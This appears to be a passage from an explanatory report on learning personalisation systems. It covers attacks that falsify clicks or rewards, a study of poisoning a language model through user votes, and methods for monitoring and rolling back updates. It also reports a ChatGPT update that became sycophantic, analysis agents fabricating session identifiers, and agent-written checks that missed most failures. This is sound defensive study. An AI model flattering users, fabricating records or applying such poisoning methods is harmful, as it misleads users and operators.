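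### How false clicks steer a bandit

People can also falsify feedback. Suppose the news site shows A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.1, and that 10% of readers would click on A and 8% on B. Over 1,000 honest visits, A gets 80 clicks and B gets 8, and the estimates are correct. Somebody who wants to promote B then adds 50 fake visits, clicks on B the five times it appears, and ignores everything else. The estimate for B rises to 12.4% and the estimate for A falls to 9.5%. B's estimate is now higher than A's, although fewer than 5% of the visits were fake, because inverse propensity scoring counts each click on B as ten.

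B's lead may not last, because once B is the favourite, the service will show it to most readers, and their honest responses will pull the estimate back towards 8%. The attacker has to keep sending fake visits to maintain the lead.

An attacker can also harm a competitor without clicking on anything. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, describe bots that repeatedly run searches to bring up a competitor's advertisement and then ignore it. This makes the advertisement seem unpopular, so the system shows a rival's more often.

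*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies a much more powerful attacker, who sits between the users and the learning algorithm, sees every choice and reward, and can change each reward before the algorithm receives it. The attacker aims to make the algorithm choose one inferior option, the target, almost every time. The paper measures the size of the attack by the total amount the attacker changes the rewards.

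Raising the target's rewards would be expensive, because a successful attacker would have to do it on nearly every visit. Jun and colleagues' attacker lowers the rewards of the other options instead, until they all look worse than the target. The algorithm then seldom tries them, so the attacker seldom has to act. For epsilon-greedy choice, with an exploration rate that falls in proportion to 1/t (where t is the number of visits so far), they proved that the total cost grows roughly as:

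(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …) × log T + σK√(log T)

Each Δ is the amount by which another option's true average reward exceeds the target's, σ measures the random variation in rewards, K is the number of options and T is the number of visits. Log T only doubles when T rises from a thousand to a million, so the manipulation needed grows much more slowly than the number of visits. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance how good the options are. In a simulation with two options and 10,000 visits, the algorithm chose the worse option 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it.

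The attacker can falsify little feedback only if exploration fades over time. MSN kept epsilon at 33%, so its service would keep trying the other articles, and the attacker would have to keep suppressing their clicks. The amount of falsified feedback would then grow in proportion to traffic. Constant exploration shows readers some worse articles, but it makes this attack harder to sustain.

The attacker must also be able to change everybody's rewards, whereas a rival with bots can falsify only the bots' own visits. That access would probably take a dishonest employee, or an intruder in the software that matches rewards to choices. Jun and colleagues point out that large services divide choosing, collecting rewards and updating between separate systems, which gives an intruder places to interfere. Such an intruder could hide an important news story from readers with particular political views.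 However, the proof assumes the attacker can lower a single reward by any amount, and a reward based on clicks can't fall below 0.

### How votes can change a language model

In the news example, honest readers eventually correct the estimate because they respond to the same few articles as the attacker. A language model can answer questions on a very wide range of subjects, and on many of them there may be no honest feedback to correct a false answer.

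Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested what a single ordinary user could do to a model that its developer retrains on users' votes. The user can prompt the model so that it sometimes gives a false answer and sometimes a correct one, then vote for the false one, without being able to write the answers directly. The researchers simulated such votes on an imaginary animal called a wag, false financial news and insecure computer code. For each subject, they trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on 200 poisoned examples mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones.

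After this training, the model picked the false statement about wags in 65% of two-option questions, up from 5% before, even though the test questions did not include the attacker's instructions. For the financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer relying on that test would not have noticed the problem.

Two-option questions make the attack look stronger than it would be in ordinary use. When the researchers asked open questions about wags or the financial news, the model went back to its original answers. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned, only 16% of its answers to open questions were false. Insecure code was easier to promote, and 200 poisoned examples were enough to make the model leave out a standard security check in 60% of its open answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that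 an attacker can more easily strengthen a behaviour the model already shows than teach it a new fact.

Ordinary feedback did little to dilute the attack. In the two-option test on financial news, 100 poisoned examples had a clear effect, and the model still picked the false answer 73% of the time when the researchers mixed those examples with 10,000 ordinary ones. This is probably because the ordinary examples concerned other subjects and did not contradict the false ones. Developers therefore can't assume that having many honest users will protect them.

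The results are less conclusive for commercial products. Hillel and colleagues found that GPT-5 produced the false answers on request 43% of the time, but they could not retrain it on votes. They warned major providers but did not test any company's actual feedback process. The attack's effect also varied greatly with the training method. With a second method, they report effects of only 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones, so their description of the two methods as comparable is hard to accept. One person can cast hundreds of votes, but the attack works only if the company trains on them.

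### Has this happened to a commercial service?

The usual example of users corrupting a learning system is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Tay was soon posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust. BBC's *Tay* reports that Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

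It is unclear how much Tay had learned from hostile users. Its website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. But users reportedly obtained some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat what they had written, which requires no learning. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) adds that other tweets were Tay's own, and that Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw. The incident is good evidence that hostile users can find a public chatbot's weaknesses within a day, but we can learn little from it about poisoning through feedback.

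Click fraud is a well-known problem in online advertising, but there appears to be no documented case of outsiders using false feedback to change what a commercial personalisation service or language model had learned. The evidence for such attacks comes from proofs, simulations and experiments on models that the researchers trained themselves. Agarwal and colleagues remark that companies typically don't publish the failures of their learning systems, so the lack of documented cases is only slightly reassuring.

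### Defences and their price

The simplest defences restrict how much feedback can come from one source. With a rate limit, the service ignores visits beyond a certain number per hour from the same device or network. This would stop a crude bot, but could also exclude people in an office or university who share a connection. An identity check, such as learning only from users who have logged in, makes fake visitors harder to create. However, the service then learns nothing from people without accounts, so its choices may suit them less well.

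A cap on each user's influence looks particularly useful for language models, where the number of false votes seems to matter more than their share of all votes. If an attacker needs 100 votes and the company uses at most five from each account, the attacker needs 20 accounts instead of one. But the cap also discards most of the feedback from the heaviest users, who may know the product best.

Applying a cap to each user's responses requires knowing who sent them. Microsoft told Personalizer's clients to leave information that identifies individual users out of the context. That protects privacy, but it also makes 50 visits from one person look much like visits from 50 people, so the client would have to apply the cap before sending any data. The client would also have to remove suspicious visits completely, because deleting only the clicks would leave a log that wrongly showed the options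 as shown but not clicked.

Another approach is to change the learning algorithm. A standard algorithm, active arm elimination, tries all the options in turn and permanently drops any that seems clearly worse than another. A few false rewards at the start can make it drop the best option, after which it never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

Lykouris and colleagues designed a version that can recover. It runs several copies of the learner side by side and sends each visit to one of them at random. The fastest copy handles the most visits and soon finds a favourite, but is easy to fool. The slower copies handle fewer visits, and therefore fewer false ones. A copy that handles 1% of visits would receive, on average, one in every 100 fake clicks. When a slower copy rules out an option, the faster copies have to drop it too. Leaving out constant factors, the expected regret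 is at most:

Σ [(K × C + log T) / Δ(a)] × log(KT)

The sum covers every option a that is worse than the best one, and Δ(a) is how much worse it is. C is the total corruption, which is the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward on each visit, added up over all visits. The loss grows in proportion to C, and the operator doesn't need to know C in advance. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that learns about as fast as possible from honest data can avoid this proportional growth.

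The client gives up some performance for this protection even if nobody attacks. With C at 0, the limit on regret is still log(KT) times a standard algorithm's, or about 16 times for ten options and a million visits. The real loss may be much smaller, since the formula describes bad cases. Algorithms designed for feedback in which any reward might be false lose even more performance. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) describes this loss as heavy. These algorithms' regret typically grows with √T instead of log T, which for a million visits means 1,000 instead of 14, before constant factors.

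Lykouris and colleagues' protection depends on the attacker not knowing which option the algorithm will pick. Fake visitors don't know this because they have to arrive before they see the page, so each adds at most 1 to C. An intruder like the one Jun and colleagues describe can watch the choices and change only the rewards that matter. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, proved that such an intruder can cause a loss proportional to K × C whatever algorithm the service uses. That is about K times the damage that an attacker with the same budget can do when acting before the choice.

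Wang and colleagues also draw on an earlier result that the better an algorithm performs on genuine data, the less tampering an intruder needs to ruin it. A good algorithm seldom returns to options that look bad, so the intruder has few rewards to change. Ordinary computer security probably matters more against this kind of attack than the choice of algorithm. Personalizer's clients, for example, had two access keys, so they could replace a stolen one without interrupting the service.

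Researchers have extended robust bandits to more realistic settings. For example, *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) covers ranked lists like those on a news page. But the basic guarantees assume that each option's true popularity stays the same. When a story that got few clicks an hour earlier suddenly gets thousands, the cause may be bots or breaking news, and an algorithm that resists the bots will also be slower to promote the news. Editors can avoid the delay by locking the story at the top of the page, provided that the service doesn't learn from those visits as if its algorithm had placed the story there.

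## How can an operator tell that a learning system has got worse?

Partial feedback makes it hard to measure the accuracy of a personalisation service, because the log has no correct answer to compare each choice with. Engineers can measure how well the model predicts responses to the offers it showed, but accurate predictions don't guarantee good choices. If 5% of visitors click, a model that always predicts "no click" is right 95% of the time but is useless for picking an offer. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026), a paper from Disney, cites a case at Netflix in which large improvements on past data did not lead to gains with live users.

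An operator can watch the reward, but a falling reward doesn't always mean the model has got worse. Suppose a news site's click rate drops from 8% to 6% on a Monday. The model may have got worse, perhaps because of faulty data. But readers may be busier on Mondays, or the news may be dull, in which case even a perfect model would have lost clicks. A steady reward can also mislead, because one big story can hold the click rate at 8% while the model gets worse at ordering the other stories.

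To separate these causes, the operator needs to know how the site would have done on the same Monday without the learning system. It can keep some users off the system and watch what they do, or estimate the answer from the service's random choices.

### Holdout groups

Clients of Braze's full-service product can divide their customers at random into as many as four groups, listed in Braze's *Get started with Decisioning Studio Pro*. The learning system chooses messages for the "Decisioning Studio Pro" group. The "Random Control" group gets random combinations of the same content on random days. The "BAU" (business as usual) group gets whatever the marketing team would have sent anyway, and the "Holdout" group gets nothing.

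Suppose that in one month 30 of every 1,000 customers in the learning group buy something, compared with 24 in the random control group, 27 in the business-as-usual group and 22 in the group that gets no messages.

| Comparison | Difference per 1,000 customers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Learning system against random control | +6 | What the system adds by choosing who gets what |
| Learning system against business as usual | +3 | Whether the client is better off than before |
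| Random control against business as usual | −3 | Whether the new content and timing, without any learning, beat the marketers' choices |
| Business as usual against no contact | +5 | Whether the old messages did any good |

The client could truthfully report a 25% gain over random choice, but the gain over its old campaigns is only 11%. Most of the 30 purchases would have happened without any message.

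Comparing the four groups also helps to explain a fall in purchases. If purchases drop in all of them, the customers or the season have probably changed. If they drop in the learning and random groups but not under business as usual, the likely cause is the content, because those two groups share it. If they drop only in the learning group, the most likely cause is the model. This reasoning can fail when a very popular offer expires. The learning group then loses more than the random group, even if the model is working well, because the system had been showing that offer to almost everyone.

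Holdouts reduce sales. Braze sets a 5% minimum for the random control group in its self-service product. At that minimum, a client with 100,000 customers would put 5,000 people in the group and, in this example, lose 30 purchases a month. With a no-contact group of the same size, the client would lose 40. The random group has some further benefit because the system also learns from its responses, but some people in the no-contact group will miss an offer they wanted.

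A small holdout also gives an imprecise estimate of the system's advantage. With 5,000 people in the random group and the other 95,000 in the learning group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.4 purchases per 1,000 customers. For a client with 20,000 customers and the same 5% holdout, it would run from −3.8 to 15.8. Because that interval includes zero, the client couldn't tell whether the system was helping at all, let alone whether it had got worse since last month.

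Other messages and mismatched reports can distort the comparison. Braze strongly discourages clients from sending separate campaigns to the same people, because those messages affect engagement in ways the system can't account for. Its self-service reports also filter out more clicks than its standard email reports do. A client that took the learning group's clicks from the self-service reports and its ordinary campaigns' clicks from the standard ones would underestimate the system.

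Adobe argues that a dedicated control group is unnecessary, but engineers at Spotify disagree. In *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation*, Zhao and Schultzberg (2026) treat a contextual bandit as a product feature that needs its own experiment, even though the bandit, like an experiment, gives different people different versions and compares the results. Their example is a checkout page where a bandit picks a "Buy Now" button for each customer. Because no single button is best for everyone, the company has to test the system that chooses the buttons, comparing it with the old button or an earlier version of the system.

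Spotify builds its bandits with its machine-learning tools and evaluates them with separate experimentation software, partly because a personalisation system needs fast responses and many types of model. Zhao and Schultzberg also warn that running bandits and A/B tests in one tool creates confusing dependencies between them. The separation also helps with monitoring, because a bug in the bandit is less likely to corrupt the measurement that should reveal it.

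### Estimating the baseline from the logs

A holdout can take weeks to show whether a system has got worse. Off-policy evaluation is faster because it uses the service's existing traffic. Agarwal and colleagues point out that inverse propensity scoring can update its estimate with every new record. An operator can therefore plot the service's actual reward next to the estimated reward of the baseline policy, minute by minute. Both lines cover the same readers and articles, so a dull news day should lower both. If the service's line falls below the baseline's, the model is probably the cause.

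But the baseline's line is much less certain than it looks. In the earlier example, the service showed article B with probability 0.1 over 1,000 visits, and B got 8 clicks, which gave an estimated click rate of 8%. Suppose B is the article the editors would have put on top, so that 8% is the estimate for the baseline. Each of the 8 visits with a click adds 10 to the sum, and the other 992 add nothing. The squares of these numbers average 0.8, so the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, is:

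√[(0.8 − 0.08²) / 1,000] ≈ 0.028

The baseline's 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of its estimated click rate, from roughly 2.5% to 13.5%. If the service got 94 clicks on those visits, its rate is 9.4%, with an interval from 7.6% to 11.2%. This interval lies entirely inside the baseline's, so the operator can't yet tell which is better.

Narrowing the baseline's interval to plus or minus one percentage point takes about 30,000 visits. MSN would get that many in half a minute at the rate used earlier, 1,000 requests a second, but Complex would need most of a day. If B's probability had been 0.01, the same precision would take about 300,000 visits, or nearly nine days for Complex, and its readers would have moved on to other news by then.

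Monitoring therefore gets weaker as exploration shrinks. In the error bound that Agarwal and colleagues give, the number of visits needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to the smallest probability the service gives any action. Cutting exploration from 30% to 10%, as Microsoft suggested to some Personalizer clients, triples the data needed to evaluate an option that the service shows only at random. The estimate is also worst where the operator most needs it, when the model disagrees with the editors, because the service then shows their article only at random instead of with high probability.

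This kind of monitoring doesn't work for an algorithm that makes no random choices. LinUCB, the algorithm in the two bridges example, is one, and Amazon Payments recently tested a contextual bandit based on it. According to Le Fil IA's *Améliorer la conversion à chaque étape du tunnel d'acquisition* (2026), an AI-written French summary of Amazon's account, the team chose this kind of rule partly because it makes every decision reproducible and explainable. That helps an auditor, but the log can't show how the baseline would have done on visits where the system chose something else. Such a team has to rely on live comparisons. So do operators of code models, because an old model's suggestions are a poor guide to a new model, as explained earlier.

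### Doubly robust estimation

An operator can make better use of the same log by adding a model that predicts rewards. Doubly robust estimation starts with the prediction for every visit, then uses the logged responses to correct it:

estimate(π) = (1/N) × Σ [ r̂(xₜ, π(xₜ)) + 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} × (rₜ − r̂(xₜ, aₜ)) / pₜ ]

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, and the other symbols have the same meanings as in inverse propensity scoring. The first term is the predicted reward for the action policy π would take. The second term applies inverse propensity scoring to the prediction errors instead of the rewards.

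Suppose that by chance B appears in 125 of the 1,000 visits instead of 100, and gets 10 clicks. Inverse propensity scoring gives 10%, although only 8% of the people who saw B clicked. If the prediction for B was 8%, the expected number of clicks in 125 showings is 10, so the correction is zero and the doubly robust estimate stays at 8%.

The name refers to the estimate being right on average if either the logged probabilities or the predictions are correct. If the probabilities are correct, the predictions can be poor, provided the prediction model did not train on the same records. If the predictions are correct, their errors average out to zero, so dividing those errors by wrong probabilities does not bias the estimate. This offers some protection when an editor overrides the service and the log keeps the wrong probability. If both the probabilities and the predictions are wrong, the estimate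 may be biased.

The method adds more precision when the reward is easier to predict. Nobody can predict which readers will click, so in the example with 100 showings a good prediction only reduces the standard error from 0.028 to about 0.027. If the reward is instead the share of a video that people watch, which averages 70% and typically varies by 10 percentage points, the standard error falls from about 0.067 to 0.010. Collecting 45 times as much data would have the same effect. Clicks are the most common reward on these services, so many clients would gain little.

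### Checking often without false alarms

A dashboard that updates every minute encourages frequent checking, and each check adds to the chance of a false alarm. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value only if the operator looks once, at a time fixed in advance. If an operator tests each day's data separately for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Testing all the data so far raises the chance more slowly, because successive checks share data, but it still reaches about 19% after ten evenly spaced checks and approaches 100% if the operator never stops checking.

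Statisticians call this peeking. In 2023, Spotify engineers described another version, the "peeking problem 2.0", which arises when an experiment repeatedly measures the same users. A team that gets a false alarm every few weeks will probably start to ignore real ones too.

An operator can track the difference in performance, service minus baseline, with a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each moment. There is a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value, however long the series runs, whereas ordinary methods give that 95% chance only for each interval separately. The operator can therefore check the results at any time and act as soon as an interval lies wholly below zero.

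Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas developed such sequences for logged bandit data in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021). The method can be understood as a bet. To test the claim that B's true click rate is 8%, a program starts with an imaginary pound and bets against the claim on each visit, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the pound ever grows to £20 is at most one in 20. If it reaches £20, the operator rejects the claim. The operator runs the same test on every possible click rate, and the rates not yet rejected form the interval.

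The intervals are wider in return. One common kind of confidence sequence, tuned to be narrowest at 1,000 visits, is about one and a half times as wide as an ordinary interval at that point. In the example, the wider interval would run from zero to nearly 17%. A confidence sequence stops the operator from drawing a conclusion too early, but it can't make up for too little data.

Some methods assume that the policy (the rule for choosing actions) stays the same while the data come in, which is untrue of a service that keeps learning. Waudby-Smith and colleagues, in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022), derive confidence sequences that remain valid when the service's policy and its users change, and combine them with doubly robust estimation.

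However, these sequences track a policy's average performance so far, so they are slow to reveal a recent fall. If the click rate is 8% for 30 days and then halves, the average on day 31 is still 7.9%. The operator can start a new sequence every week, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 5%, 52 sequences would produce up to 2.6 false alarms a year on average. At 1%, they would produce about one every two years, but the intervals would be wider and the warnings slower. The operator can accept more false alarms if each one only sends an engineer to look at a chart than if each one switches off the service.

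### Who is behind the average?

Even a precise overall figure can hide a group that the service treats badly. Amazon Payments ran its bandit on the pages that lead customers to sign up for one of its products. AWS's *Artificial Intelligence* blog reports a "high single-digit conversion lift for one audience". According to Le Fil IA, this came from a seven-week A/B test in which a second population gained nothing. If the two groups were the same size and the first gained 8%, the combined gain would be about 4%, which would describe neither group.

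AWS says the content was the constraint, not the model. This is plausible, because a system that chooses between messages can't help people whom none of the messages suit. But the result could also mean that the model lacked useful facts about those customers. A control group that received messages chosen at random from the same set could help settle which explanation is right. If certain customers in that group clearly responded better to one message than another, there was a pattern that the model had missed.

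Checking every group separately leaves less data for each estimate. If the operator splits its users into 20 equal groups, each group's interval is about 4.5 times as wide as the overall one. Testing 20 groups at the 5% level also gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The operator can require stronger evidence for each group, but then it will miss more real problems, particularly in small groups. It also has to know which group each user belongs to, and it will find harm only in the groups it checks.

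*AURA* describes a way to look for problems without naming the groups first. A language model reads the record of each viewing session on two streaming services, including what the service recommended and what the viewer did, and judges whether the recommendations were good. Other language-model agents sort the bad sessions into types of failure and suggest causes. In one pair of runs, judging about 198,000 sessions cost $571, and the agents' analysis added about $31. At that price, an operator could afford to check far more sessions this way than its staff could read.

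Most of the failures concerned taste, such as the wrong genre. But on the family service the agents also found 533 sessions with suggestions unsuitable for the viewer's age, about one session in 180, which is too few to move an average much. The system labelled this problem "medium" and wrong genres "critical". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the labels measure how often a failure occurs, not how much harm it does, so they keep safety problems in the results even when the numbers are small. An operator would still have to rank the problems itself, because most parents would consider a horror film more serious than a wrong genre.

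The agents' findings need checking. In an early run, one stage generated 904 false session identifiers and attached real collection names to them, which made them look plausible. The program now deletes any identifier that isn't in the data. Three other language models agreed with the judge's verdicts 96% of the time on one service and 88% on the other, but people have not yet done a separate audit. The system also seems better at detecting problems than at finding their causes. The agents proposed two fixes for the most common failure on the second service, but when engineers tested them on past data, neither made any difference beyond random variation.

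The American retailer Target uses a language model to spot bad recommendations before they could show up in sales figures. *MOSS* (Nesen, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model scores pairs of products from 1 to 10 for how well they go together. It gave the lowest score to nappies and oven cleaner as recommendations for someone looking at beer. In more than six months, the system found two confirmed faults in how Target served its recommendations. The scores don't depend on users' responses, so a change in shoppers' mood can't lower them.

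The judge makes many mistakes, though. In a test against human reviewers, 47% of the live version's alerts were wrong, and it missed 42% of the bad recommendations. A different prompt did better on both counts but produced more alerts than the human reviewers could handle. On a measure combining both kinds of error, the live version was barely better than the similarity scores Target already had (0.56 against 0.53, where 1 is perfect). Nesen and colleagues also had to monitor the judge for drift, because a change in its scores could come from either the recommendations or the judge.

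These tools work best alongside a simple measure of results. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) studied AI agents that improve programs and write the checks meant to detect when those programs fail. On programs that adjust a service's computing capacity to demand, the agents' checks missed 95% of failures in the first generation, 79% in the second and 64% in the third. A simple rule based on the outcome missed 8%. The task was not personalisation, but the result is a good reason not to rely only on a learning system's own checks.

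### Complaints

When the reward counts a harmful outcome as a success, as with the unsuitable loans discussed earlier, the first sign of trouble may be a complaint months later. A client that stores the reference number of each choice can trace a complaint to the model version that made the choice. It can then compare complaints per 1,000 showings across versions and options. Even a few complaints can matter when the harm is serious, so a client shouldn't wait for statistical significance before reading them.

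Many products make complaining difficult. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. Forms that listed problems to choose from always included the quality of the answer, but only some included harm, bias or offensive content. If a form doesn't list harm, the company could receive thousands of reports about accuracy and few about harm for that reason alone.

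Frik and colleagues tested a new feedback tool with 13 eBay users, who readily used the thumbs-down icon for an unhelpful answer. But when asked to imagine a more serious problem, such as a harmful answer, some passed over the icon and looked for a way to report the problem or contact customer support. A monitoring system that counts only thumbs ratings would therefore tend to miss the worst cases. Some products accepted feedback on their websites but not on phones, so people who only used a phone would appear to have no complaints.

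Companies can also look for dissatisfaction in what people write to a chatbot. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) compared users' messages with their own reports of dissatisfaction. The messages contained useful clues, but users did not always state their dissatisfaction openly. In English, comparing a message with the user's previous one made dissatisfaction easier to detect. The useful clues also varied between languages, so a detector that works well in English may underestimate dissatisfaction among speakers of other languages.

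An operator that surveys its users also needs somebody to analyse their answers. *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a product team at Google that surveyed its users continuously but analysed their comments by hand. When no trained researcher was available, the team sometimes had no consistent feedback on how users felt. Automatic sorting can keep the analysis going, but a person still has to decide what to do about a complaint.

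### Effects that take months

A service can get worse while its reward per visit improves, because people who leave stop contributing to the average. Suppose a news site has 1,000 readers who each visit once a day. Half of them click 10% of the time and half click 2% of the time, so the site gets 60 clicks a day and a click rate of 6%. If the second half stops visiting, the click rate rises to 10%, although the site now gets only 50 clicks. The operator can detect the decline by dividing clicks by the original 1,000 readers, which shows the rate falling from 6% to 5%.

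Off-policy evaluation can't detect this kind of decline, however much data it uses. It estimates how the baseline would have done on the visits that took place, but the learning system has already influenced who visits and what they like. Only a holdout group kept on the baseline for months can show how many of those readers would have stayed. When Google hid some videos from a group of users, as described earlier, the loss of satisfaction kept growing during the four-week test, so a shorter test would have understated it.

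A long holdout can hide part of the difference between the two groups, because someone who deletes their cookies or buys a new phone may end up in the other group. The baseline also has to remain a fair comparison. An ordering chosen by editors is still fair after a year because they keep choosing fresh stories, but on a news site a frozen copy of the model goes stale within days. A learning system could get worse every month and still appear to improve relative to the frozen copy, because the copy gets worse faster.

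## How are updates checked, stopped and undone?

An operator can stop some bad updates before any user sees them. The first chance is when a client connects a new system. Personalizer started with an empty model, and its apprentice mode let that model train on the client's live traffic without changing what users saw.

In apprentice mode, the shop from the opening example would send its list of offers with its own choice first. The service would always return that first offer, so every visitor would see the shop's choice while the model learned to imitate it. Microsoft advised clients to switch to online mode, in which the model chooses, once the model matched the existing system's choices 60–80% of the time.

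Microsoft describes this match both as how often the model agrees with the baseline and as a ratio of their rewards. The two figures should be similar, because the service can credit the model with a real response only when the model would have made the same choice as the baseline. For the same reason, the model could never beat the baseline in apprentice mode. If the match is 70%, the model's reward on the other 30% of visits is unknown, so its total reward would not necessarily be 30% lower.

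Apprentice mode was a good test of whether a client had connected the service properly. If the match rate stalled below 60%, Microsoft told clients to look for missing facts about the visit, unsuitable ones such as exact timestamps, and rewards that the site had failed to send.

Apprentice mode didn't test the model's own choices on users. At a 70% match, the model would have picked a different offer from the existing system on 300 of every 1,000 visits. Users would first see those choices after the switch to the online system, when random exploration also began. Microsoft therefore warned that apprentice mode couldn't measure the benefit of the service. An A/B test in that mode would have compared the old system with itself. A cautious client could put 5% of its visitors on the online system first and compare them with the rest.

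Apprentice mode was also slow for small clients. Microsoft estimated that a client training on past data might need about 50,000 events to reach the recommended match. At the minimum of 500 decisions a day, collecting them would take 100 days. The method worked less well when human editors chose the baseline, because they might promote a story for reasons missing from the model's data, such as a celebrity being in the news. Microsoft suggested adding such facts to the data or trying online mode for a limited time.

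### Changing the learning settings automatically

Once a service is online, somebody has to decide when to change its learning settings. Personalizer could do this itself with a feature called Auto-Optimize, which was on by default for new clients. It periodically searched for better settings and used off-policy evaluation to estimate the reward that each would have earned, normally over the last two weeks. Microsoft set two conditions for replacing the current settings:

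- The new settings had a higher estimated average reward.
- The lower end of their 95% confidence interval was above the lower end of the current settings' interval.

Suppose the current settings have an estimated reward of 0.30, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.35, and the new ones have 0.31, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.36. Auto-Optimize would apply the new settings because they meet both conditions, but the evidence that they are better is weak. If the estimates were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.06 to +0.08, and the new settings would have roughly a 40% chance of being worse.

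Both estimates come from the same log, so they share some of their errors, and the difference between them may be clearer than this calculation suggests. However, neither condition tests that difference. The second condition adds nothing to the first when the two intervals are equally wide, as they are here, but it matters when the new estimate is less certain. For example, settings with an estimate of 0.33 and an interval from 0.23 to 0.43 would fail it, which is a sensible protection against adopting settings because of a few chance clicks.

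Searching through many settings makes the problem worse, and neither condition corrects for the number tried. Suppose Auto-Optimize tries 20 alternatives that are all exactly as good as the current settings. If their errors are independent and each interval is as wide as those above, the highest of the 20 estimates will typically be about 0.35 by luck.

A stricter rule, however, would be too slow for most clients. Under the same assumption of independence, confirming a real improvement from 0.30 to 0.31 would take about 50 times as much data, or nearly two years instead of two weeks, and by then the result would be out of date for most of them. Microsoft's rule is a reasonable way to tune a shop's offers, because swapping one set of settings for another that is about as good does little harm on average, but passing it is not good evidence that an update is safe.

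Auto-Optimize also made changes harder to trace, because it overwrote the old settings at times the client didn't choose. The client could see a history of up to 24 runs and reapply settings from it, but Microsoft told any client needing an audit trail or backups to save its own copies of the settings.

### Seldonian guarantees

Microsoft says that its rule draws on research into Seldonian algorithms, which take their name from a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), define these algorithms by a limit on how often they may return a harmful result:

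Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, and a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns after training on D. The function g measures undesirable behaviour, and any value above 0 is unacceptable. If δ is 0.05, the algorithm must have at least a 95% chance of returning an acceptable solution.

To meet this condition, the algorithm divides the data into two parts. It uses the first to pick one candidate and the second to test whether that candidate is safe. Because the test uses separate data, a candidate that did well by luck in the first part has no advantage in the second. If the test doesn't give enough confidence that the candidate is safe, the algorithm returns "no solution found", and the operator keeps the existing system.

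For Auto-Optimize, g could be the current settings' reward minus the new settings' reward. If the figures of 0.31 and 0.30 came from the second part of the data, and the estimates were independent, the new settings would fail the test. The operator could also define g by something other than reward. For example, a lender could require 95% confidence that a new policy would not increase the number of loan defaults. Auto-Optimize had no such condition, so new settings could pass by increasing applications for harmful loans.

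Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on a simulation of people with type 1 diabetes, in which a policy decides how much insulin to inject before a meal. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. They call this version quasi-Seldonian because it relied on a statistical assumption that is reasonable but not strictly true.

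The guarantee covers one update at a time, which makes it less useful for a service that updates constantly. An operator that allows a 5% risk of harm on each hourly update could get 1.2 harmful updates a day on average. The guarantee also assumes the data represent future users, and it usually limits average harm rather than the harm to each person. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can't prevent behaviour that nobody thought to define as undesirable.

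A newer method can adopt part of an update instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how much more likely the new policy can be than a trusted older one to choose any given action. The operator states how much harm it will tolerate, and data from the older policy determine how strict the limit must be. The stricter the limit, the closer the service stays to its old behaviour. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as answering medical questions and designing molecules, but not on personalisation. The method assumes that nothing but the policy changes, which would be a poor assumption for a news site.

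### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Language-model companies also test new versions before release, as Cursor does with Composer. The best-documented failure of such tests is the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. It was a periodic update trained partly on user feedback, not continuous learning. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several reward signals when it trains such an update. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

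The finished model then went through several checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Small A/B test with users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI also ran safety tests, but those that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users. It measured deception and false statements mainly to track progress. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the concerns testers raised were about tone and style.

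OpenAI had to choose between trusting good test results and acting on a vague doubt about the model. It launched the model, and later said this was "the wrong call". The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared, because one of its measures was the same kind of thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating that had helped to train the model. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing.

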